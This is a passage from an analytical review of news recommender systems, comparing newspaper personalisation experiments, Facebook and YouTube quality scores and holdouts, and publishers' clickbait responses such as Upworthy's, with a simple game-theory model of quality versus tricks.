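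The newspaper assigned 1,108 long-standing readers to either the ordinary ranking or the dynamic one. The dynamic lists scored 0.98 for dynamism, compared with 0.95 for the ordinary lists. They were also slightly more varied and slightly less like what people had read before. The authors conclude that they steered readers towards more dynamic reading, but their figures describe the lists people saw. They do not report the freshness of the articles people then read.

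No difference in accuracy was statistically significant. The team measured accuracy with NDCG, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the articles a person clicked were near the top of the list. The dynamic ranking scored between 5% worse and 4% better, depending on the part of the site. If the test could not distinguish a 5% drop from chance, it cannot rule out a loss of that size. Freshness is also an easy value to accommodate, since readers want new news as much as editors do. The result shows no trade-off between clicks and freshness, but it is weak evidence about values that readers do not share, such as giving space to a dull but important court case.

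### Why the two newspapers disagree

The difference in algorithms probably explains much of the difference in results. The German system picked one category for each person and took an article from it, which was likely to make its recommendations repetitive. The Dutch system scored articles one by one, so an article about tax could appear beside one about football if both had features that the reader liked.

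In Germany, the algorithm's article took a place that an editor would have filled, whereas at *Het Financieele Dagblad* the editors kept their five highlighted articles and the recommendations appeared in extra boxes and on a separate page. Someone who reads the editors' choices and then a few articles from a second source will usually read a more varied selection that day, even if the second source is quite narrow.

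Time may also matter, since the German narrowing grew as people made more visits and the Dutch comparison covered a single month. Both results could easily be true. The German evidence is stronger on cause and effect because people were randomly assigned a version, while the Dutch evidence has the advantage of covering everything its participants read on the site.

Variety can be measured for each reader or across the whole readership. Suppose ten people each see five articles. If an editor shows everyone the same five, each from a different section, every list is varied but only five articles are shown in total. A recommender that gives each person a different five from her favourite section produces narrow lists, but shows 50 articles in total. The Dutch figures follow this pattern. The newspaper published about 70 articles a day. The editors' highlighted lists included 30% of them and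 one reader's recommendations 12%, while the recommendations to all 115 readers together included 77%.

### Controlled personalisation at *Aftenposten*

Most older newspapers that personalise their pages keep some positions for editors and set rules for the rest. *Controlled Personalization in Legacy Media Online Services* calls this controlled personalisation. At *Aftenposten*, editors place the first four articles and three or four others further down. They also decide which articles the software may choose from. The paper reports a 34-day test in the winter of 2023–24 with about 58,000 subscribers on their phones. The test compared two algorithms, the newspaper's standard score and the personalised score, which gives personal interest a 20% weight.

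Click-through rate rose by 14.6%, almost entirely because readers scrolled less and saw 11.7% fewer articles. Clicks per reader rose by only 1.17%. The researchers take this as a sign that people found what they wanted with less effort. That is reasonable, though scrolling also leads people to stories they were not looking for. IJNet's *How Norway's Aftenposten reinvented its homepage with AI-powered personalization* reports gains of about 25% in subscribers' click-through rate and up to 11% in subscriptions for the newspaper's approach as a whole. The controlled test did not measure subscriptions or cancellations.

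Personalisation did some good and no harm by the paper's measures of journalistic value. Together, readers in the personalised group saw 245 different articles a day, compared with 142 in the other group, and their clicks were spread slightly more evenly over the newspaper's sections. These figures describe each group as a whole, so they could rise even if each person's reading became narrower. The share of a typical reader's clicks that went to the most popular articles fell from 87.6% to 84.0%, which is better evidence that individual habits changed.

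The paper's list of the most displayed sections is less reassuring. Local news from Oslo fell from third place to eighth, and politics dropped from ninth out of the top ten. The weekend magazine moved up from fifth to third, and football entered the list. An evenness score treats a display moved from Oslo news to football as neutral or even welcome, provided that it makes the distribution flatter. Many editors would not. (Opinion pieces by outside contributors moved up too, which they might like better.)

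Editors want readers to learn about many subjects and meet opinions other than their own. They also want readers to have some news in common, and according to the paper, *Aftenposten*'s editorial rules exist partly to preserve a "shared reality". These aims can conflict. When the number of different articles in circulation rises from 142 to 245 a day, two subscribers are less likely to have seen the same ones. The first few positions are the same for everybody, which limits this effect.

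In *Empowering Editors*, Klimashevskaia, Elahi and colleagues compared editors with a recommender at another Norwegian newspaper, *VG*. They studied 272 feature, sport and celebrity articles behind its paywall in June 2023, some placed by editors and some by the recommender. Editors kept control of hard news. The editors' and algorithm's selections were almost equally varied in topic, with entropies of 1.02 and 1.09 respectively, but the editors concentrated much more on a few popular articles. Click-through rates were 2% for editors and 3% for the algorithm, but nothing was randomised, and the algorithm could not choose an article that an editor had already placed. This suggests that editors and algorithms need not differ much in variety when both are choosing among light stories.

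### The *Ekstra Bladet* contest

The German and Dutch results suggest that the choice of algorithm matters a good deal, so it would help to compare many algorithms on one newspaper. The 2024 round of the RecSys Challenge, an annual contest for builders of recommenders, came close to this. *EB-NeRD* (Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues, 2024) describes the data, which came from the Danish tabloid *Ekstra Bladet* and covered six weeks in the spring of 2023. The dataset contains 1.1 million users, 125,541 articles and almost 38 million records of what a user had seen and clicked.

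The 145 teams had to predict which of the articles on a user's screen she had clicked. The organisers ranked the teams by AUC, the measure of click prediction that the Microsoft News studies used. They also reported four measures meant to reflect editorial values. Diversity is the average difference between the articles in a list, as it was at *Het Financieele Dagblad*. Serendipity is how far the list differs from what the user has read. Novelty is higher for less popular articles, and each extra point means the typical article has half as many clicks. Coverage is the share of available articles that appear in at least one user's list.

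The organisers calculated these by giving every system the same 250 new articles and asking for a top five for each of 200,000 users. The table comes from the results in Kruse, Lindskow and colleagues (2024), *RecSys Challenge 2024*. Its last three columns give the percentage of recommendations in each category.

| System | AUC | Diversity | Serendipity | Novelty | Coverage | News | Entertainment | Auto-generated |
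|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| :D (winner) | 89.2 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 3.7 | 63% | 41.6 | 4.5 | 0.0 |
| BlackPearl | 88.2 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 4.9 | 32% | 4.2 | 36.4 | 5.0 |
| Tom3TK | 87.1 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 4.8 | 61% | 10.6 | 22.3 | 0.5 |
| axi2017 | 86.9 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 9.9 | 40% | 2.5 | 12.8 | 34.8 |
| hrec | 86.7 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 11.2 | 22% | 28.3 | 0.3 | 50.1 |
| Most clicked | 59.7 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 3.1 | 2% | 20.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
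| Longest total reading time | 59.5 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 3.2 | 2% | 60.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random | 50.0 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 11.1 | 100% | 16.0 | 8.4 | 38.0 |

The top two systems were about one point apart on AUC, yet news made up 42% of one system's recommendations and 4% of the other's. Half of the fifth-placed system's recommendations were articles that software had written or assembled. If systems that predict clicks equally well can produce such different front pages, a publisher could often avoid the supposed conflict between engagement and editorial values by choosing the system its editors prefer, with little loss of accuracy in predicting clicks.

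The contest does not quite prove this. The AUC figures were calculated from readers' clicks on real screens. Nobody had seen the 250 new articles when the systems ranked them, so there are no clicks to show whether readers would have chosen BlackPearl's entertainment or :D's news. Some of the strange mixtures may only be due to the lack of popularity figures, which the models normally depend on.

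Some of the data behind those figures contained information from the future that an editor laying out a front page would not have, including how popular an article was going to become. The organisers let teams use it because a ban would have been hard to enforce. Without it, the AUC of the winning team's main model fell from 88.6 to 77.0, while BlackPearl's fell only to 82.2. The teams ran these checks in different ways, so the results do not give a corrected ranking. Even without leaks, recommenders tend to score better on logged data than in live use. At *Het Financieele Dagblad*, the accuracy score was 0.71 on old logs and around 0.5 in the live test.

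The contest did not compare the systems with editors either. The organisers describe their simple baselines as traditional editorial selection methods, but these were a random list and lists of the articles with the most clicks, reading time or displays, not front pages put together by *Ekstra Bladet* editors. The leading systems predicted clicks far better than any of these lists. The most-clicked list was the most diverse in the table, although it showed everyone the same five articles.

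Kruse and colleagues also found that many systems gave men and women different news. Among the 32 best entries, women received on average 6.3 percentage points less sport than men and 2.6 points more entertainment. Diversity, coverage and the other two measures hardly differed between the sexes, so an editor who looked only at those measures would have missed the difference in topics.

A deeper weakness is that these measures don't assess whether a story is true, well reported or important. The random list beat the winning system on serendipity, novelty and coverage, and came within 0.02 of it on diversity, though no editor would publish a front page chosen at random. A list scores well if its stories are varied, unfamiliar and unpopular, which are sometimes good qualities in a newspaper. But if a recommender left the day's most important story out of every reader's list, its coverage of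 the 250 articles would fall by less than half a percentage point.

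## Quality scores at Facebook and YouTube

The quality scores that large social platforms use are meant to capture whether a post is true or well made, unlike the measures in the *Ekstra Bladet* contest. According to Cunningham and colleagues, most platforms give these scores substantial weight and so accept some loss of engagement, at least at first, in exchange for better posts. Facebook and YouTube followed users for months or years to see whether that loss lasted.

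### Raters, models and rules

*On YouTube's recommendation system* (YouTube, 2021) describes evaluators around the world who follow published guidelines. To judge how "authoritative" a video is, they ask whether it delivers what it promises, what expertise its aim requires, and what reputation the speaker and the channel have. To judge whether it is "borderline", or close to breaking YouTube's rules, they consider whether it is inaccurate, deceptive, intolerant or potentially harmful. YouTube also relies on doctors for videos about health. It trains a model on the evaluators' decisions and uses the model to score every video.

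The questions resemble the Tsinghua experts' criteria, with reputation added. Reputation is a useful clue when an evaluator can't check a claim, but it favours established channels over an unknown reporter with a true story.

Facebook has also used professional raters, who scored how well posts inform, connect or entertain people. But several of its quality scores needed no raters. One, called "click-gap", depended on how much traffic a website attracts without Facebook, on the theory that a site with few other visitors is probably low quality. Others used a site's position in the web's network of links, or marked down copied material. Such rules are easy to apply, but they concern where a post came from rather than its content. For example, a test for copying would mark down a reposted flood warning but not an original lie.

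A quality score can also be based on the mix of people who react to a post. In an internal Facebook study of comments from 2020, those that drew reactions from across the political spectrum tended to be more respectful and helpful than those popular with one side. Although this kind of score is calculated from engagement, it is a quality score because it is the same for every viewer.

A quality score is one more term in the ranking formula's sum, and its weight can depend on the subject. YouTube promotes news and information videos more strongly the more authoritative they are, and demotes any video that its model classifies as borderline. For music and entertainment, it thinks clicks, watch time and viewers' opinions work well. It treats news differently because someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat.

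In 2021, Facebook took another approach to politics and stopped using predicted comments and shares to rank political posts. This requires only a model that recognises political posts, but it doesn't separate good ones from bad ones.

Quality scores can have large effects on what people see. After YouTube began demoting borderline videos in 2019, Americans spent 70% less time watching borderline videos it recommended from channels they didn't subscribe to. But YouTube's own classifiers decided which videos counted as borderline, so the figure can't show how many misleading videos the classifiers missed.

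### Two years with fewer quality terms

Platforms usually decide whether to launch a change after a one- or two-week experiment. They may also keep a holdout group for six to twelve months to measure the combined effect of a team's work. At Facebook, a short test and a long one would have led to opposite decisions about quality scores.

Facebook assigned a random group of users, called the "minimal integrity holdout", to a feed with fewer quality terms. The most important missing terms penalised clickbait and "ad farms". (Facebook's *People, Publishers, the Community* (2019) describes its work against web pages "with little substance and disruptive ads".) After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users.

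The one-month result comes from a leaked internal document and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. Cunningham and colleagues give a size only for the one-month result, so it is unclear how much activity Facebook would have lost. The comparison also covered many quality terms at once, some of which may have contributed nothing.

A change that raises daily activity can lower it in the long run if it also makes slightly more people leave. Suppose, with invented numbers, that removing the quality terms makes each remaining user 0.4% more active but causes one extra user in 10,000 to leave each week. After two weeks, total activity is still up by 0.38%. The gain disappears after about 40 weeks, and after two years activity is down by about 0.6%.

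A two-week test would be unlikely to detect those departures, because only two extra users in 10,000 would have left by then. If about 1% of users leave each week anyway, the experiment would need nearly 8 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The 0.4% gain appears on the first day, so an engineer who compared the groups after two weeks would see the gain but not the departures, and would remove the quality terms.

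YouTube had a similar experience when it lowered the ranking of "trashy" or tabloid-style videos. Its engineering head, Cristos Goodrow, told the investor John Doerr that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks. Within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group. In 2021, YouTube reported an eventual gain of 0.5% over two and a half months. The company has an interest in showing that acting responsibly is good for business, and it gives no margin of error for such a small change. But the account is somewhat more believable because it includes the early loss, which is an awkward detail in a success story.

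Facebook's result is good evidence of a Goodhart divergence, although the goal was long-term use rather than editorial quality. Removing quality terms from the formula gave predicted engagement more influence over the feed. Short-term activity rose, as intended, but long-term activity fell. The comparison doesn't show why users became less active, though the obvious guess is that they gradually opened the app less because the articles kept disappointing them.

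The results also give a company a commercial reason to use quality scores, but only those that help keep users. A penalty on clickbait may recover its cost within a year, but ranking a careful report on pensions higher might never do so, even though an editor would want it near the top.

A short test can show the right direction of an effect but miss most of its size. In 2018, Facebook gave some users a partly chronological feed, and their time on the platform was down by 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended. In a 2020 experiment, time on the platform was 20% lower on average over three months. The two experiments used different feeds and different users, so the longer duration explains only part of the difference.

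Meta, Facebook's owner, now also runs holdouts of content. According to Meta's *Integrity holdouts*, the company exempts a small subset of rule-breaking content from immediate enforcement to see what enforcement achieves. These holdouts can show how far a rule-breaking post would have spread, but not whether two years of such posts would drive people away.

### From views to watch time

YouTube's best-known change of metric would have failed a short test for a simpler reason: misleading videos can increase views. Until 2012, YouTube's recommendations relied mainly on clicks. Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. The fan clicks on a video whose title and thumbnail promise the match, but it shows someone in a bedroom talking about it. The fan keeps trying other videos, and each disappointing one adds a view.

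In March 2012, YouTube began to reward watch time. Daily views fell by about 20% in one day, as Goodrow recalls in Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*. Views should fall if fans looking for a match find it on the first try. A test that counted views would therefore have recorded the improvement as a serious failure, and running it longer would not have helped because views were the wrong measure.

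Cunningham and colleagues cite YouTube's report that more people kept using the site in the long run. That report is weaker evidence than a holdout would be, because the change affected the whole site and YouTube was also growing for other reasons.

Watch time had problems too. Goodrow admits to staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. By 2019, YouTube was developing a measure called "quality watch time", which was supposed to favour videos more acceptable to advertisers and the public. Fortune (2019) reported that the company had not yet decided how it would work. The choice of metric affected more than ranking, because YouTube also used such metrics to decide how to pay its staff.

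### Do engaging posts have lower quality?

Facebook's internal research gives the strongest evidence that engagement and quality diverge. A 2019 analysis found that posts with higher predicted engagement were significantly more likely to count as low quality under the company's own scoring system. Unlike a list of popular posts, this analysis compares quality with the prediction used in ranking. Another analysis from that year found that people outside the United States, mostly in Kosovo and Macedonia, ran a substantial share of the most popular American pages and groups for Black, Christian and Native American users. They mainly copied posts that had already drawn a lot of engagement.

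Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, wrote in 2018 that people engage more with a post as it gets closer to breaking the rules, even when they later say they don't like it.

YouTube disagrees. It has seen no evidence that borderline videos are more engaging on average, and says that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than videos saying the Earth is round. But a video's view count depends partly on how often YouTube recommends it, and YouTube was already demoting conspiracy videos. A better comparison would be how often people watch each kind of video when YouTube recommends both equally often. Even if borderline videos are dull on average, a few could be extremely engaging, and those few would matter most for ranking.

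Judgements of quality also depend on who defines it. When Facebook began publishing lists of its most-viewed posts, the Integrity Institute, a group of people who have worked on platform safety, checked them. Between 60% and 80% of the posts in 2021 and 2022 failed its basic tests, for example because they came from an anonymous account or contained copied material. *Widely Viewed Content Report, 2022 Q3* (Allen, 2022) found little change that autumn in the number failing. Facebook's staff, however, considered the lists to have "no low quality content", according to the Wall Street Journal. The Institute's tests would fail a good recipe posted by an anonymous account but could pass an original falsehood posted by a named person.

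Removing engagement ranking does not necessarily improve a feed, even if engaging posts tend to be worse. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment during the 2020 American election that gave some consenting users of Facebook and Instagram a chronological feed and left others with the usual one. Princeton SPIA (2023) gives the sample as 23,000 people on Facebook and 21,000 on Instagram. The share of untrustworthy posts was about 70% higher in Facebook's chronological feed than in its usual one, and about 20% higher in Instagram's. However, Facebook's chronological feed contained less uncivil language.

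The usual feed ranked posts using quality terms as well as engagement predictions, and a chronological feed loses both. Tech Policy Press' *What Can We Learn From the First Studies* points out that a chronological feed also has no penalty for "hyper-active attention seekers", who can reach the top just by posting often.

Facebook also changed the usual feed during the experiment. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues, 2024) notes that the company made 63 emergency changes to the feed around the election, partly to reduce the visibility of untrustworthy news. Using a separate Facebook dataset, the researchers found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy news fell by about 24% after election day.

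The size of that fall gives a rough idea of how much the emergency measures contributed. In the experiment, the untrustworthy share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, or 0.591 times as large. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24% throughout the experiment, then without them it would have been $0.591/0.76 = 0.78$ times the chronological feed's share, or 22% lower, which is about half the measured difference. The real adjustment should be smaller, because the experiment started in late September and the fall began only on 3 November. But the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently, and a surge of false claims about the election may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

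Bagchi and colleagues conclude that ranking can reduce misinformation, but that its benefits depend on settings a company can reverse without telling anyone. According to Horwitz's book, some Facebook employees said the company dropped the emergency measures for the sake of growth.

### What the posts on screen cannot show

Facebook's usual feed selects posts partly by quality, so engagement and quality can look opposed among the posts people see even when they aren't opposed among all posts.

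Suppose that quality $Q$ and predicted engagement $E$ both follow a standard normal curve, with correlation $\rho$ among all available posts. The feed adds them together with equal weights and shows the top 10%. With normal curves, the sum $Q+E$ is independent of the difference $Q-E$. Choosing posts by their sum therefore reduces the variance of the sum, to 0.169 of what it was, and leaves the variance of the difference unchanged. The correlation among the posts shown is

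$$\rho_{\text{shown}}=\frac{0.169(1+\rho)-(1-\rho)}{0.169(1+\rho)+(1-\rho)}$$

The table gives the result for three values of $\rho$. Average quality is measured in standard deviations above or below the average post, so a chronological feed, which doesn't select posts, would score zero.

| Correlation among all posts | Correlation among posts shown | Average quality, ranking by both | Average quality, ranking by engagement only |
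|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.52 | 1.41 | 0.53 |
| 0 | −0.71 | 1.24 | 0 |
| −0.3 | −0.83 | 1.04 | −0.53 |

In every row, engagement and quality look strongly opposed among the posts shown, even where more engaging posts are better overall. A researcher who studied only those posts would conclude that engagement works against quality, whether or not it does.

An observer who compares the ranked feed with a chronological one might make the opposite mistake and conclude that ranking by engagement improves what people see. In the bottom row, engaging posts tend to be worse, but the ranked feed still beats the chronological one by 1.04 standard deviations because it also uses quality scores. Without those scores, it would be 0.53 standard deviations worse than the chronological one. Guess and colleagues' finding is therefore compatible with Facebook's internal analyses.

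A platform can avoid the problem by rating a random sample of all the posts it could have shown, including those it ranked too low for anyone to see. Outside researchers can rarely do this because they don't have the low-ranked posts.

### Asking the viewer

Clicks and expert ratings both leave out what viewers say they want. Platforms can collect this third kind of signal by surveying viewers about particular posts. Viewers answer these surveys for themselves, whereas experts apply the same criteria no matter who will see the post.

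*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared what Twitter's ranking chose with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, the researchers recruited 806 users and collected the top ten tweets in each person's engagement-ranked feed and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw these tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

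The ranked tweets scored slightly better overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but among political tweets the ranked ones scored 0.18 lower. Readers also rated the ranked political tweets as much angrier, by 0.75 standard deviations. The difference in what people wanted was small, and the participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter's users in general. Even so, it suggests that engagement is a poorer guide to what people want in politics than in other subjects.

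The researchers then re-ranked each person's roughly 20 tweets by that person's own answers and kept the best ten. The new list was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-ranked one, almost entirely because re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets attacking the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before.

A trained rater judging civility would mark down an insult from either side, so expert ratings and user surveys can lead to quite different feeds. The pool of 20 tweets limits the finding because it may have contained few polite tweets from the other side. When the researchers broke ties between equally wanted tweets by choosing the less hostile one, hostility fell sharply and readers did not get more tweets from their own side.

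By 2016, Facebook was asking more than a thousand people a day to rate their feeds (Zhang and Chen, 2016, *Using Qualitative Feedback to Show Relevant Stories*). Members of this "Feed Quality Panel" rated their own experience, which is a different task from assessing quality for everyone. YouTube asks viewers to give videos one to five stars and counts only the time spent on those with four or five as "valued watchtime". Few people answer on any given day, so the company trains a model to predict how everyone else would have answered. It keeps some answers out of training to check the predictions.

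Such predictions are weak for any single post. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. Surveys have one advantage over clicks, however. A platform can choose at random which posts to ask about, so the keenest users don't dominate the data as they do in engagement logs. (They can still dominate if they are the ones who reply.)

The answers also depend heavily on the question. "Worth your time" is such a low bar that it barely separates good posts from very good ones. One YouTube survey used a scale from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding" to spread the answers out. People may like a post and still deny that it is "good for the world". Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose that wording because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. If so, the survey was partly a way of getting users'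 approval for a judgement that experts had already made. This might make demoting posts easier to defend in public, but it weakens the survey as independent evidence that the experts were right.

### Meta and YouTube in 2025 and 2026

Meta has withdrawn many of its published rules on quality. According to the change log in its *Content Distribution Guidelines*, the company removed 14 guidelines about posts it demoted in July 2025, including those on ad farms, click-gap, unoriginal news articles and sensational health claims. It had already dropped its penalty for broadly distrusted news publishers in March 2023.

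In many earlier entries, Meta stated that it no longer demoted the posts in question. In July 2025, it gave a reason for only one of the 14 removals from the public list, so the ranking system may still apply the other 13 demotions. Meta's *Reducing the distribution of problematic content* still lists clickbait and links to ad-filled websites among the content whose distribution it reduces. If Meta has stopped penalising ad farms, it has given up one of the two quality terms that mattered most in its long comparison.

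According to PPC Land's *Facebook introduces stronger measures against unoriginal content creators* (2025), Facebook announced later that month that it would reduce the reach of accounts that repeatedly post other people's work without credit.

In October 2023, Meta replaced a general guideline for borderline posts, such as sexually suggestive photographs or profanity, with personalised demotion. Meta's *Types of Content We Demote*, updated in July 2025, explains that the company makes such posts less visible to people who prefer not to see them. Because the penalty varies between viewers, it is no longer a quality score. Personalised demotion seems reasonable for swearing, since people differ about it, but it would be a poor way to handle a false claim about vaccines, because the people who most want to see the claim may be those it misleads.

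*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), Meta's newest work, describes a model trained on survey answers to the question "To what extent does this video match your interests?" The model's predictions of a match are right 63% of the time, compared with 48% for Meta's older rules. The final ranking formula uses the model's predictions to move videos up or down. In a test on more than 10 million users, total engagement rose by 5.2% and low survey ratings fell by 6.8%.

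Meta says people also see more high-quality videos with the model. But the survey questions are about interests, and a well-made video can match someone's interests even if its claims are false. Violations of Meta's rules fell by only 0.34% in the test.

Meta's researchers have also tested which question best predicts whether people come back. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Retentive Relevance*, collected about 200,000 answers to three questions in 18 countries. A model using past behaviour and other information about each user predicted with 78% accuracy whether the person would return the next day. Adding answers to "Was this video worth your time?" didn't improve it, and answers about interests made no significant difference. Adding answers about how likely people were to return for more posts like the one they had just seen raised the accuracy to 83%. That question comes close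 to asking people to make the prediction themselves, so the improvement is less surprising than it sounds.

When the company used predicted answers to the return question in ranking, sessions per user rose by 0.03% and reports of bad posts fell by about 1.4%. The test lasted 14 days, and the paper acknowledges that it doesn't establish any longer-term benefit. Facebook's two-year holdout is a good reason to take that limit seriously, because Facebook also saw an early gain in activity when it removed its penalties for clickbait. In this test, however, complaints fell as well.

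YouTube still combines several signals. Its director Todd Beaupré says in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that "no metric on its own is a good indicator of value." He gives the example of someone who keeps watching for a payoff that never comes. This adds to watch time, and YouTube can learn that the viewer was disappointed only by asking them.

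## How publishers respond when engagement is the target

Facebook's and YouTube's holdouts measured effects on viewers, but publishers also watch what a ranking rewards and change what they make. When publishers' aims differ from the platform's, this is the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law. The website Upworthy is the best-known example in publishing.

### Upworthy and Facebook's feed

Upworthy promoted uplifting videos and stories under headlines that hid what they were about, so readers had to click to find out. In one headline quoted in NPR's *Upworthy Was One of the Hottest Sites Ever* (2017), Upworthy promised to explain "an absolutely ridiculous standard of beauty in just 37 seconds". A traditional headline, such as the Guardian's "Shell's future in Nigeria in doubt", tells readers enough to decide whether they want to know more.

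The site developed this style partly by showing different visitors different headlines for the same item and counting the clicks. Researchers now have an archive of more than 32,000 of these tests. *The evolution of online news headlines* (Nickl, Moussaïd and Lorenz-Spreen, 2025) summarises two analyses of the archive, which found that longer and more negative headlines got more clicks.

In *News Feed FYI*, which announced a change to Facebook's ranking, El-Arini and Tang (2014) explained that clickbait posts got a lot of clicks, so the feed showed them to more people and placed them higher. Yet when Facebook asked users which headlines they preferred, 80% of the time they chose ones that helped them decide before clicking whether to read the article.

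The August 2014 change added a signal for whether people came straight back to Facebook after clicking a link. It also added the ratio of clicks to likes, comments and shares, since a link that many people open but few discuss has probably disappointed them. Both signals are still engagement metrics, and both can penalise useful news that people read quickly.

Upworthy's traffic fell by more than three quarters, and more than half of that loss had happened seven months before Facebook announced its measures against clickbait. By Upworthy's own figures, its monthly visitors fell from a peak of 87 million to 68 million in December 2013, 49 million in January 2014 and about 20 million in November 2014.

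An earlier change fits the dates better. In December 2013, Facebook said in *Helping You Find More News to Talk About* (2013) that it would show "high quality" articles a bit more prominently and meme photos a bit less. It is unclear how Facebook's system classified Upworthy's pages, and a change described as "a bit" does not suggest a 44% drop in two months.

Upworthy gave several explanations for the decline. It told Digiday that it saw no evidence of a change in visits from Facebook and that its traffic in late 2013 had been a spike. An analyst at the measurement company comScore replied that normal cycles would not explain drops of 30%. When the decline continued that spring, co-founder Eli Pariser blamed the company, according to Benton Institute's *Upworthy's Traffic Is Still Headed Down* (2014). In 2017 he told NPR that Facebook had wanted to promote its own content over other people's.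 Amy O'Leary, the editor who took over the site's stories, told Fortune (2015) that she didn't know whether one Facebook change was responsible.

Facebook's ranking change probably caused much of Upworthy's decline, since the site had grown through the feed and was exposed to any change in it. But spikes in traffic also end on their own, and readers may have tired of the headlines. Nobody measured the quality of Upworthy's stories before and after the ranking changed, so the case is a plausible but undemonstrated example of Goodhart divergence.

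In 2015 Upworthy gave up clickbait, and its co-founder Peter Koechley apologised for having "unleashed a monster", according to Nieman Lab's *A year into its new original content strategy*. The company let some of its writers go and hired others to produce original stories, with fact-checkers and data analysts on the editorial staff. By 2017 it had adapted to Facebook's new ranking, as it had to the earlier one. Its website still had only about 20 million visitors a month, but its videos and articles were reaching about 200 million people a month inside Facebook's feed.

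### Forty million headlines

Upworthy's headline style outlasted the site's decline. Nickl and colleagues studied about 40 million English-language headlines. About 9 million came from the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Times of India* and ABC News Australia from 2000 onwards, and about 30 million came from news sites in 20 countries from 2010 onwards. For comparison, the researchers also measured Upworthy's headlines from 2013 to 2015 and the titles of 2.3 million scientific preprints.

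Software recorded each headline's length and whether it contained a verb, a pronoun or a question word such as "why". It also recorded whether the headline was a full sentence or only a noun phrase, like "Second Thoughts on Lighter Sentences for Drug Smugglers", and whether its tone was positive or negative. The researchers then estimated how each feature changed from year to year.

Headlines grew by about one word every four years. Verbs, pronouns, question words and negative tone became more common, and positive tone became rarer. Noun phrases, which made up about half of the *New York Times*'s headlines in 2000, declined. On many of these features, news headlines became less like scientific titles and more like Upworthy's headlines.

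Headlines changed about as much at outlets that an independent chart rated as reliable as they did at less reliable ones, although the comparison left out the chart's two lowest categories. A change in subject matter doesn't explain the shift, because the same trends appeared within individual sections of the *New York Times*, including sport and world news. Negative headlines and headlines written as full sentences increased faster at right-leaning outlets than elsewhere.

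The study could not test whether competition for clicks, a plausible explanation, was the cause, because its statistical models include only the year and much else in publishing changed between 2000 and the 2020s. Web pages have room for full-sentence headlines that might not fit a print column. Journalists may also copy one another's style whether or not it works. Nickl and colleagues cite an experiment in which journalists rewriting headlines for the web made them longer, although length had no effect on clicks.

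Not all of these features are faults. A longer headline with a verb may tell readers more, which is what Facebook's users said they wanted. The pronouns and question words are more suspicious, because "Here's why she quit" leaves out both who quit and why. But a count of pronouns can't distinguish that headline from "Minister says he will resign", since each contains one.

A sharper test would be to check for a break in the trend when a large platform changed its ranking. McCutcheon's thesis, *Large-Scale News Headline Quality Analysis*, analysed 451 million headlines from 2016 to 2023 with a method that could detect such a break. Clickbait rose and stayed higher after three of five major events, but the thesis did not examine changes in ranking.

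### A model of competing creators

Theory can isolate the incentive that the headline data cannot. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model publishing as a game in which each creator makes one item and chooses two amounts. The first is its quality, $q$, which readers like. The second is the amount of gaming tricks, $g$, such as clickbait or gratuitous outrage, which readers dislike but which still raise engagement. In the paper's simplest version, the creator's cost $c$, the engagement $M$ and the item's value to the reader $u$ are

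$$c=q+\gamma g,\qquad M=q+g,\qquad u=q-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha$$

Here a unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of tricks costs $\gamma$, which is between 0 and 1. The reader's tolerance for tricks is $t$, and $\alpha$ is the value of an item made with no effort. A reader leaves if $u$ would be negative, so the platform recommends the item with the highest $M$ among those with $u$ of at least zero. A creator earns 1 if the platform recommends its item, and bears the cost of making it either way.

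Suppose there are two creators and all readers are identical, with $t=1$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $\gamma=0.2$. A unit of tricks adds as much engagement as a unit of quality but takes a fifth of the effort, so each creator uses as many tricks as readers will tolerate. That limit is $g=q+0.5$, where $g$ is the amount of tricks and $q$ is the amount of quality. Beyond the first half-unit, creators must add a unit of quality for each unit of tricks to keep readers from leaving.

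| Creator spends | Tricks | Quality | Engagement | Value to reader | Quality if tricks were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.0 |

Neither creator can settle on a fixed budget, because the other would spend slightly more and win every reader. In equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing strategy alone, each picks a budget at random, with every amount from 0 to 1 equally likely. A creator who spends 0.7 wins 70% of the time, so its average winnings equal its spending.

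Quality and tricks rise together down the table because readers tolerate more tricks when the quality is higher. Someone might forgive a lurid headline on an excellent investigation but not on a rewritten press release. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks rise together for any number of creators if readers are identical and tricks take creators some effort. When readers differ in tolerance, the pattern holds among items aimed at the same kind of reader but not necessarily across the whole platform.

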